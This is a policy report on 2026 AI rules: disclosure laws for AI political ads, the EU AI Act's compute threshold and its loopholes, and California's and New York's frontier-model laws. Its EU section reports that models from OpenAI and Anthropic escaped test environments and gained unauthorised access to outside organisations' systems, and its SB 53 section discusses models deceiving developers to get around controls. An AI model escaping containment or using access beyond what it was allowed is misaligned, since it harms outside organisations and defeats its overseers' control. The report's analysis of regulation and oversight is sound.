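More than 30 states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, and the most common kind requires a disclaimer instead of banning the media, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. No federal law requires a disclaimer. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns made heavy use of advertisements containing AI-generated media.

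Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites Poynter, a journalism institute, for these figures. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70 percent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI.

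That share does not measure how many campaigns broke the law. Some ads ran in states without a disclosure rule, and some used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, which many deepfake laws would not cover. But the undisclosed share of all AI ads was probably even higher. The researchers found some ads by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes ads that carry one easier to find, and Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) calls its count an underestimate because AI can go unnoticed.

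In the project's September count of 164 ads, the 69 percent without a disclaimer accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Campaigns spent roughly $550,000 on each of these ads, compared with roughly $345,000 on each ad with a disclaimer. They may have avoided disclaimers on the ads they cared about most, or spent more in states that did not require them.

Franz and Ridout (2026), two political scientists who help direct the Wesleyan project, link the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. But a state law does not guarantee disclosure. New York requires it, yet a 43-second ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed AI-made versions of his opponent, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, chatting in a park. Small text named the campaign that paid for the ad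 but did not mention AI, according to Goldin (2026) in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

Enforcement of a disclosure law can also come after the vote. Jonathan Lockwood posted a series of AI videos while running in a Republican congressional primary in Oregon, which he lost in May. In July the state was still investigating whether he had broken its two-year-old disclosure law, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. A disclosure ordered then would come too late to inform voters in that primary, so a disclosure law has the same timing problem as a defamation suit unless campaigns comply from the start.

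Nobody can say how many labels the disclosure laws produced without comparing states that have such laws with states that do not. Some campaigns may have labeled their ads to follow the rules of social media platforms, most of which require disclosure in political ads. The party imbalance also complicates enforcement. Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81 percent of the ads in the October count, so even an impartial authority would mostly pursue one party, and a partisan authority could defend selective enforcement by pointing to the imbalance.

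Full compliance might not have changed many votes. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-made version of the Democrat James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico called the ad a lie about a candidate. Viewers could not learn from an AI label which of the opinions in the monologue Talarico holds. Travis Ridout told *Fortune* that voters who recognise an ad as AI-made may still be influenced by the misinformation in it. Experiments on labels suggest the same about written arguments.

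## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Act also regulates models before they have produced any particular picture or text. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, depend mainly on how much computation went into training. If training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

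Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers who give a model away under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

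### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. Nobody can observe this risk while a developer is still planning a model. The amount of training computation is easier to know at that stage, and it tends to rise with capability.

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. After each attempt, a program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Researchers have found that the error falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a law under which the error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so doubling the compute lowers the error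 by about 10 percent. Models with lower errors have generally been able to do more, though a lower error doesn't translate directly into any particular dangerous skill.

Compute also suits a rule that applies in advance. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips long before training starts, so they know roughly how much computation they will use. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that outsiders can verify the figure, which they could do from records of chips or cloud services. Heim and Koessler conclude that no other available measure works as well for a first selection of models.

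A high threshold also spares small developers. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. They put the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. A university laboratory that adapts somebody else's model for medical research spends a tiny fraction of that.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

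Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, and is not itself the legal test. The rule therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for danger.

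Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider reports it to two significant figures and explains the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later training may take the model over it.

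A provider may argue in its notification that, in exceptional cases, its model poses no systemic risk. It can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one whose model used 5 × 10^25. Safeguards such as filters for dangerous answers do not help the provider's case, because the classification is what obliges it to maintain them.

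The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Because both kinds of error in the proxy can be corrected, the threshold is weaker than a rule in Schauer's strict sense. But the provider of a harmless model above the threshold must meet the duties until the Commission accepts its case against them. The provider of a dangerous model below the threshold has no such duties until the Commission notices the model and informs the provider of its decision.

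Article 51 lets the European Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks to it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission says in its FAQ that it "must" adjust the threshold when technology requires this. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have done so, although lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that year.

### What the Commission counts

The guidelines date from July 2025 and are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also set a much lower figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video.

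The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for models with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. A draft had put it at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models in its sample came from non-commercial researchers and did not represent what the Act should cover.

Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. In the sample, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and would fall below the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and would exceed it, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

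The two conditions are only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. A chess program is not general-purpose, regardless of its training compute, because it generates neither language nor pictures.

For the 10^25 line, a provider should in general count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

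- The count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), and the training of any existing parameters that the developer built into the model.
- It includes the work of generating private synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. Material that the developer discarded counts too.
- It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, and the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.
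- It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model from which a new model learns, and of auxiliary models that score answers during training.

Leaving safety tests out of the compute count is sensible, because developers near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. But it is much harder to defend leaving out parent models, for reasons given in the section on loopholes.

### A run of 29 days

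To estimate compute from hardware, a provider multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. Together the chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25 operations. They pass the lower figure of 10^23 in less than seven hours.

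A second method estimates training compute from the model's design. For many large language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. A 27-day run on the same chips performs about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens.

The table shows how small changes affect that 27-day run. In the rows on synthetic data, a model of the same size generates a trillion tokens, and the company keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the full trillion takes about 10^24 FLOP.

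| Version of the 27-day run | Compute that counts | Presumption applies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent utilisation | 9.3 × 10^24 | no |
| 45 percent utilisation | 1.05 × 10^25 | yes |
| 40 percent, plus private synthetic data | 1.03 × 10^25 | yes |
| 40 percent, plus the same data, published | 9.3 × 10^24 | no |
| 40 percent, plus 10^24 FLOP of safety tests | 9.3 × 10^24 | no |

If the company could count only the synthetic text it kept, the third version would stay below the threshold, at 9.4 × 10^24. The Commission includes the rejected text because the company could not have picked the best tenth without it. The fourth row shows that companies can reduce their count by publishing the data. Publishing it would not make the model less capable, but it would give competitors the data.

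The estimates are also imprecise. The European Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate within 30 percent, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A company that reports 9.3 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.2 × 10^25. This tolerance makes sense for a forecast made before training, but a provider that wants to stay below the threshold can choose the lower of two defensible utilisation figures.

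### Changing somebody else's model

Many companies start from a model that another company trained. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips another month. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it isn't.

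The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level. A much lower threshold would cover many people. Pistillo and Villalobos note that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

They propose that fine-tuning should count towards a threshold once it adds 15 percent more compute. Under their scaling law, 14.4 percent more compute lowers the error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. The Commission set its line at one third more compute, which by the same law lowers the error by about 4 percent, roughly twice that minimum.

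Both figures are based on the assumption that the danger of a modification grows with the compute used for it, which is doubtful. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, and according to one study that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, even 0.1 to 1 percent can drastically improve performance on particular tasks. A company could use that much to turn a general model into one that specializes in breaking into computer systems, without becoming its provider. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risks, so the Commission could depart from the one-third figure in such a case. It would first have to learn of the modification, however.

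The rule also leaves a narrow gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose the original developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a buyer adds 2.9 × 10^24, slightly less than a third as much. The finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but the original developer never crossed the threshold and the buyer does not count as a provider. A single modifier can push a model past the threshold by at most a third this way. If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning itself, all of the compute would have counted.

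### More ability for less compute

Developers can also make a model more capable without raising its training-compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos examined several techniques for doing this before the Commission published its guidelines, which settled some of the questions they had raised. The table compares their estimates of the compute saved with the Commission's rules. They gave no estimate for reasoning training.

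| Technique | Saving in training compute | Counted in the EU | Not counted in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | little or none | all of it | nothing |
| Distillation | up to about 10 times | training the new model, generating private data | training the parent model |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent | training both the small and the enlarged model | the saving itself |
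| Reasoning training | no estimate | adjusting the model, probably also its attempts | training the models that score the attempts |
| More compute for each answer | about 100 times | nothing | all of it |

In distillation, a new and usually smaller model learns from the answers of a stronger one. The reduction in compute varies a lot. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Another team distilled a small model from one of the Llama models with a fiftieth of the compute. Two related methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, also cut training roughly tenfold.

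Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a parent model above the threshold but markets only a model distilled from it. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its answers took 2 × 10^24, and training the new model took 4 × 10^24. The Commission's list of exclusions leaves out the parent's training compute, so the new model counts as 6 × 10^24 FLOP and needs no notification.

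Another passage in the guidelines supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's "lifecycle", and it names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), published by the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute toward distilled versions. Under this reading, the compute counted for the marketed model in the example would exceed 5 × 10^25. But the exclusion of parent models applies whether or not the parent "coincides with the concerned model", so a company could argue that its own parent model's compute is excluded. The lifecycle reading serves the rule's purpose better, because the company could otherwise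 sell abilities that came from a covered model without any of the duties.

The lifecycle reading does not extend to competitors. A competitor that trains its own model on answers collected from a public chatbot must in principle count the compute used to generate those answers, but it usually does not know how large the chatbot's model is.

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a finished model and continuing to train it. The guidelines require a provider to add the compute used to train the smaller model to the compute used for the expansion, which closes one loophole. But a developer could still use expansion to stay below the threshold. If expansion halves the compute needed, a developer that counts 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations gets a model as good as one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25.

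Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The model makes many attempts at tasks with checkable solutions, and a program reinforces the approaches that succeed. The Commission's guidelines do not name this method, but the compute used to adjust the model clearly counts toward the threshold. The compute used to generate the attempts, including the failed ones, probably counts too, because the attempts resemble private synthetic data. The guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train reward models that score the attempts.

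Even when all training compute is counted, reasoning training weakens the link between compute and ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because extra reasoning training brought larger gains than a bigger initial training run. GPT-5 was still the stronger model, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

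The largest loophole is that developers can improve a model's results without more training, by letting it think longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, this method can replace even more training compute, but each answer then takes far more compute to produce.

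That price limits the loophole, because a developer pays for extra training once but for longer answers every time. It could hardly serve millions of users this way just to avoid a notification. But someone who wants a single answer to a dangerous question may be willing to pay a thousand times the normal price. The Commission could not count this compute before release anyway, because the provider does not yet know how users will run the model.

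### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, as chips get faster and companies build larger data centres. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 floating-point operations in Epoch AI's database at the end of 2024. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimate a 90 percent probability that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expect the number of models added to grow each year.

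The early counts are compatible with this forecast. According to Epoch AI, developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. If that pace continued from June 2025, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, near the low end of the forecast range. Kumar and Manning expect the pace to increase. The public counts are also minimums, since many developers do not disclose how much compute they used.

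Much of this growth comes from models that don't meet the Act's own standard. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. GPT-4 was the strongest public model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses the same amount of compute in late 2026 gets a better model than GPT-4, but one well behind the leaders. The Act still presumes that this model is among the most advanced, and the company has to prove otherwise.

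The Commission could raise the threshold, but whether it should depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger lies in being more advanced than other models, because nobody has yet prepared for what the newest models can do, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the leading models. If it lies in what a model can do in absolute terms, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, a model does not become safer because a rival has released a better one. Training methods also keep improving, so models trained with 10^25 FLOP become more capable each year. On that view, the threshold should stay where it is or even fall.

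The Act's definition follows the first view. The guidelines, however, describe no clear way for a model to lose its classification if the presumption was correct when its provider notified the Commission but newer models have since overtaken it. They describe periodic reassessment only for models that the Commission designated.

### Stopping just below the line

England's window tax, described in the first section, led to clusters of houses with nine windows when the tax was higher for ten. A fixed compute threshold could similarly lead to clusters of models trained with just less compute than the threshold.

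Suppose the extra duties cost a developer €4 million per model, and each additional 10^24 FLOP above the 10^25 threshold earns it €1 million after paying for the chips. A developer whose ideal model would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would gain €2 million by crossing the threshold and lose €4 million, so it stops just below. One whose ideal model would use 2 × 10^25 would gain €10 million, so it crosses. As a result, no models are trained between 10^25 and the break-even point of 1.4 × 10^25, and models cluster just below the threshold.

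The cluster does little for safety. Under the scaling law above, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an error only about 5 percent higher than one trained with 1.4 × 10^25. The rule also does not affect how much compute the largest companies use, because they train far above the break-even point.

Companies do stay just below legal thresholds in other fields. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws, such as the duty to set up a works council, applied from 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms stopped just short of that size. The economists estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and that the total loss, given France's fairly rigid wages, was 3.4 percent of national income.

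No AI developer is publicly known to have held a training run below 10^25 for this reason, but that is weak evidence that none has. The French economists had data on whole populations of firms, whereas only a few dozen models have come near the line, and many developers keep their figures secret. The tolerance of 30 percent would also make any cluster harder to detect.

There are reasons to expect less clustering just below the EU threshold than in France. The French authorities could not declare that a firm with 49 workers had 50, but the Commission can designate a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations if its abilities justify it. Stopping there would also draw attention to the developer. But a French firm that stays small gives up real output, while an AI developer that stays under the threshold can distil a model or give it more computing time to answer, and lose much less. Developers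 are therefore more likely to game the EU rule with these techniques than by stopping training just short of the threshold, and this would be harder to see in the data.

### A first filter and its rivals

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They defend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but argue that regulators should not use it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. The EU roughly follows this advice. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model and assess its risks, and the results determine what else it must do. For a company with a $10 million training budget, an unnecessary assessment would take some money and time, but a needless ban on release would keep it from selling the model.

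Critics mostly object that the threshold misses models it should catch. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, wrote in 2024 that compute thresholds leave out many techniques that dramatically improve performance, because those techniques add nothing to training FLOP. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that such a threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos quote both and share the concern, but want to fix the threshold rather than abandon it.

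They propose adjusting the threshold for each technique. A distilled model would fall under the EU rule from 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, and an enlarged one from 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24. This would treat equally capable models more alike. But in their examples, distillation reduces compute by anywhere from about twofold to fiftyfold, so a uniform factor of ten would be wrong for many models. Developers would also have to determine which technique they had used, though most large models combine several. That would make it harder to meet Schuett's requirement that people be able to tell with little effort whether a rule covers them.

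Another proposal is to test models' abilities directly. The European Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future, and Article 51 already allows it to add them. Benchmarks would identify small but capable models that fall below the compute threshold. But they can do so only after training, when the developer may already be using the model. The developer also usually runs the test, and a company that wanted a low score could test the model without the tools or thinking time that make it strong.

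Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that would rise with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number would be manageable, but a company could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its competitors had used, including the most secretive ones. The regulator could publish the compute of the largest run each year, provided that the leading developers reported theirs truthfully.

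Some of the alternatives are based on the company instead of the model, and the laws of California and New York combine a compute threshold of 10^26 with company size. The AI Act does not consider the developer's size when it classifies a model, so if a start-up and a large company each distil a powerful model, neither has the extra duties until the Commission designates its model.

### Models that nobody sells

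These calculations matter only if the Act covers the model. The Act's duties fall on providers, who place models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer decides whether to market its model, so it can train one with 10^27 FLOP, use it only among its own staff, and argue that the Act does not apply.

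The Commission interprets marketing broadly, which limits this argument. Under its guidelines, a model also counts as marketed if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that ranks applicants for jobs at the developer's Dublin office would probably count. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot is essential to that product, since human programmers could in theory write it instead. A model used only for experiments seems not to count.

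Events in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) disagree and say the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

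The text of the Act supports the lawyers' view where a company never markets the model and does not need it for a product. The Commission has a better case if the model is already on sale or later goes on sale. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts when the main training run begins, and the provider must assess risks throughout it. The duty to notify before training ends would also make little sense if the Act applied only from release. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and a company could ask the EU's courts to reject it.

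Even under the Commission's reading, a dishonest developer might still be able to avoid its duties. After an incident, it could decide not to market the model after all and distil the model's abilities into a smaller one. Whether the duties would then apply to the smaller model depends on the same unsettled question about parent models.

Incident reports, which help a regulator learn about models it has not designated, have a similar problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the next incident involves a model outside the Act, the office may have to rely on the company to report it voluntarily.

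Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading providers dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

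The Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

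## California and New York: compute combined with company size

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has adopted the same two thresholds for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

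### From a federal order to state law

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order required companies to report to the federal government on how they trained, tested and protected models above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

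By then California legislators had already used the larger number in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

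SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, mostly requires disclosure and contains no general duty of care. Newsom had objected that the earlier bill left out small models, but SB 53 leaves them out too.

### What counts towards 10^26

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a model trained on broad data for general use, using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The 10,000-chip cluster in the previous section's example would need about 290 days to perform that many operations.

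The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold. The Act does not mention synthetic data or the parent models used in distillation, which the European Commission's guidelines address, so a developer close to the threshold has to guess whether to count the compute used for them.

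A developer counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has used that much computing power itself or intends to. The law therefore doesn't cover a start-up that downloads and fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, even if the result is more dangerous than the original. The EU's one-third rule covers at least the largest modifications of this kind.

California's law is broader than the EU's on models that nobody sells. It applies to developers based on what they train, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff is still a frontier developer. If the developer is also large, it must assess the risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

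### One law, three triggers

Compute determines whether the Act applies, revenue determines how much a developer has to do, and harm determines which dangers it must write about and which incidents it must report.

| Duty under SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Role of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | needed | not needed | none |
| Make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | needed | not needed | defines the subject |
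| Report critical safety incidents | needed | not needed | usually must have occurred |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | needed | needed | defines the risks to cover |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | needed | needed | defines the risks to cover |
| Send the state summaries on internal use | needed | needed | defines the risks to cover |

The basic facts include the release date, the languages a model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The framework takes much more work, because a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It must also review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

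"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

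The words "single incident" exclude a good deal of harm. If a model working unsupervised defrauded a thousand companies of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A court might treat one coordinated campaign as a single incident, but it would have more difficulty doing so if unconnected criminals had each used their own copy of the model.

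### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

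Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's parameters, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, was probably not reportable either, because no injury is publicly known and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a greater danger of catastrophe. Herbosch considers the same incident reportable under the EU's AI Act.

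A strict definition of a reportable incident keeps the state from receiving many minor reports. But officials could learn from harmless incidents before a serious one occurs, and SB 53 mostly lets developers decide whether to report those.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and only from large developers. A small frontier developer that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law but risks no fine under these provisions. It still may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and those staff can sue if it does.

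The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. A large developer can also be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. This gives the framework some force, but it gives companies a reason to promise little in it.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. It applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost exceeded $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI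 Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word. The differences lie in reporting and supervision:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from the moment they determine that it happened or have good reason to believe it did.
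- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners, renew it every two years and share the office's running costs.
- The office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements.
- Universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

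The power of New York's new office to make rules could matter most. The office could add duties without a new statute, though it probably could not change the thresholds in the existing one. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

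### Who is covered now

Neither law names companies. SB 53 almost certainly covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, describes these three as having a clear lead among US developers and lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other US companies developing frontier models. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test, so whether SB 53 covers them depends on whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. New York's law covers no companies until January. After that, its office will have to publish a list of the large developers that have filed.

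No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Outsiders would struggle to judge how well companies comply, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state's first anonymised summary of these reports is due by 1 January 2027.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not override state statutes by itself. A court would have to find that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to legislate.

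### Regulating the company instead of the model

Nearly three months before SB 53 became law, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, argued that lawmakers should stop using models as the trigger for regulation. They proposed covering any developer that spent more than a set amount, for example $1 billion, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

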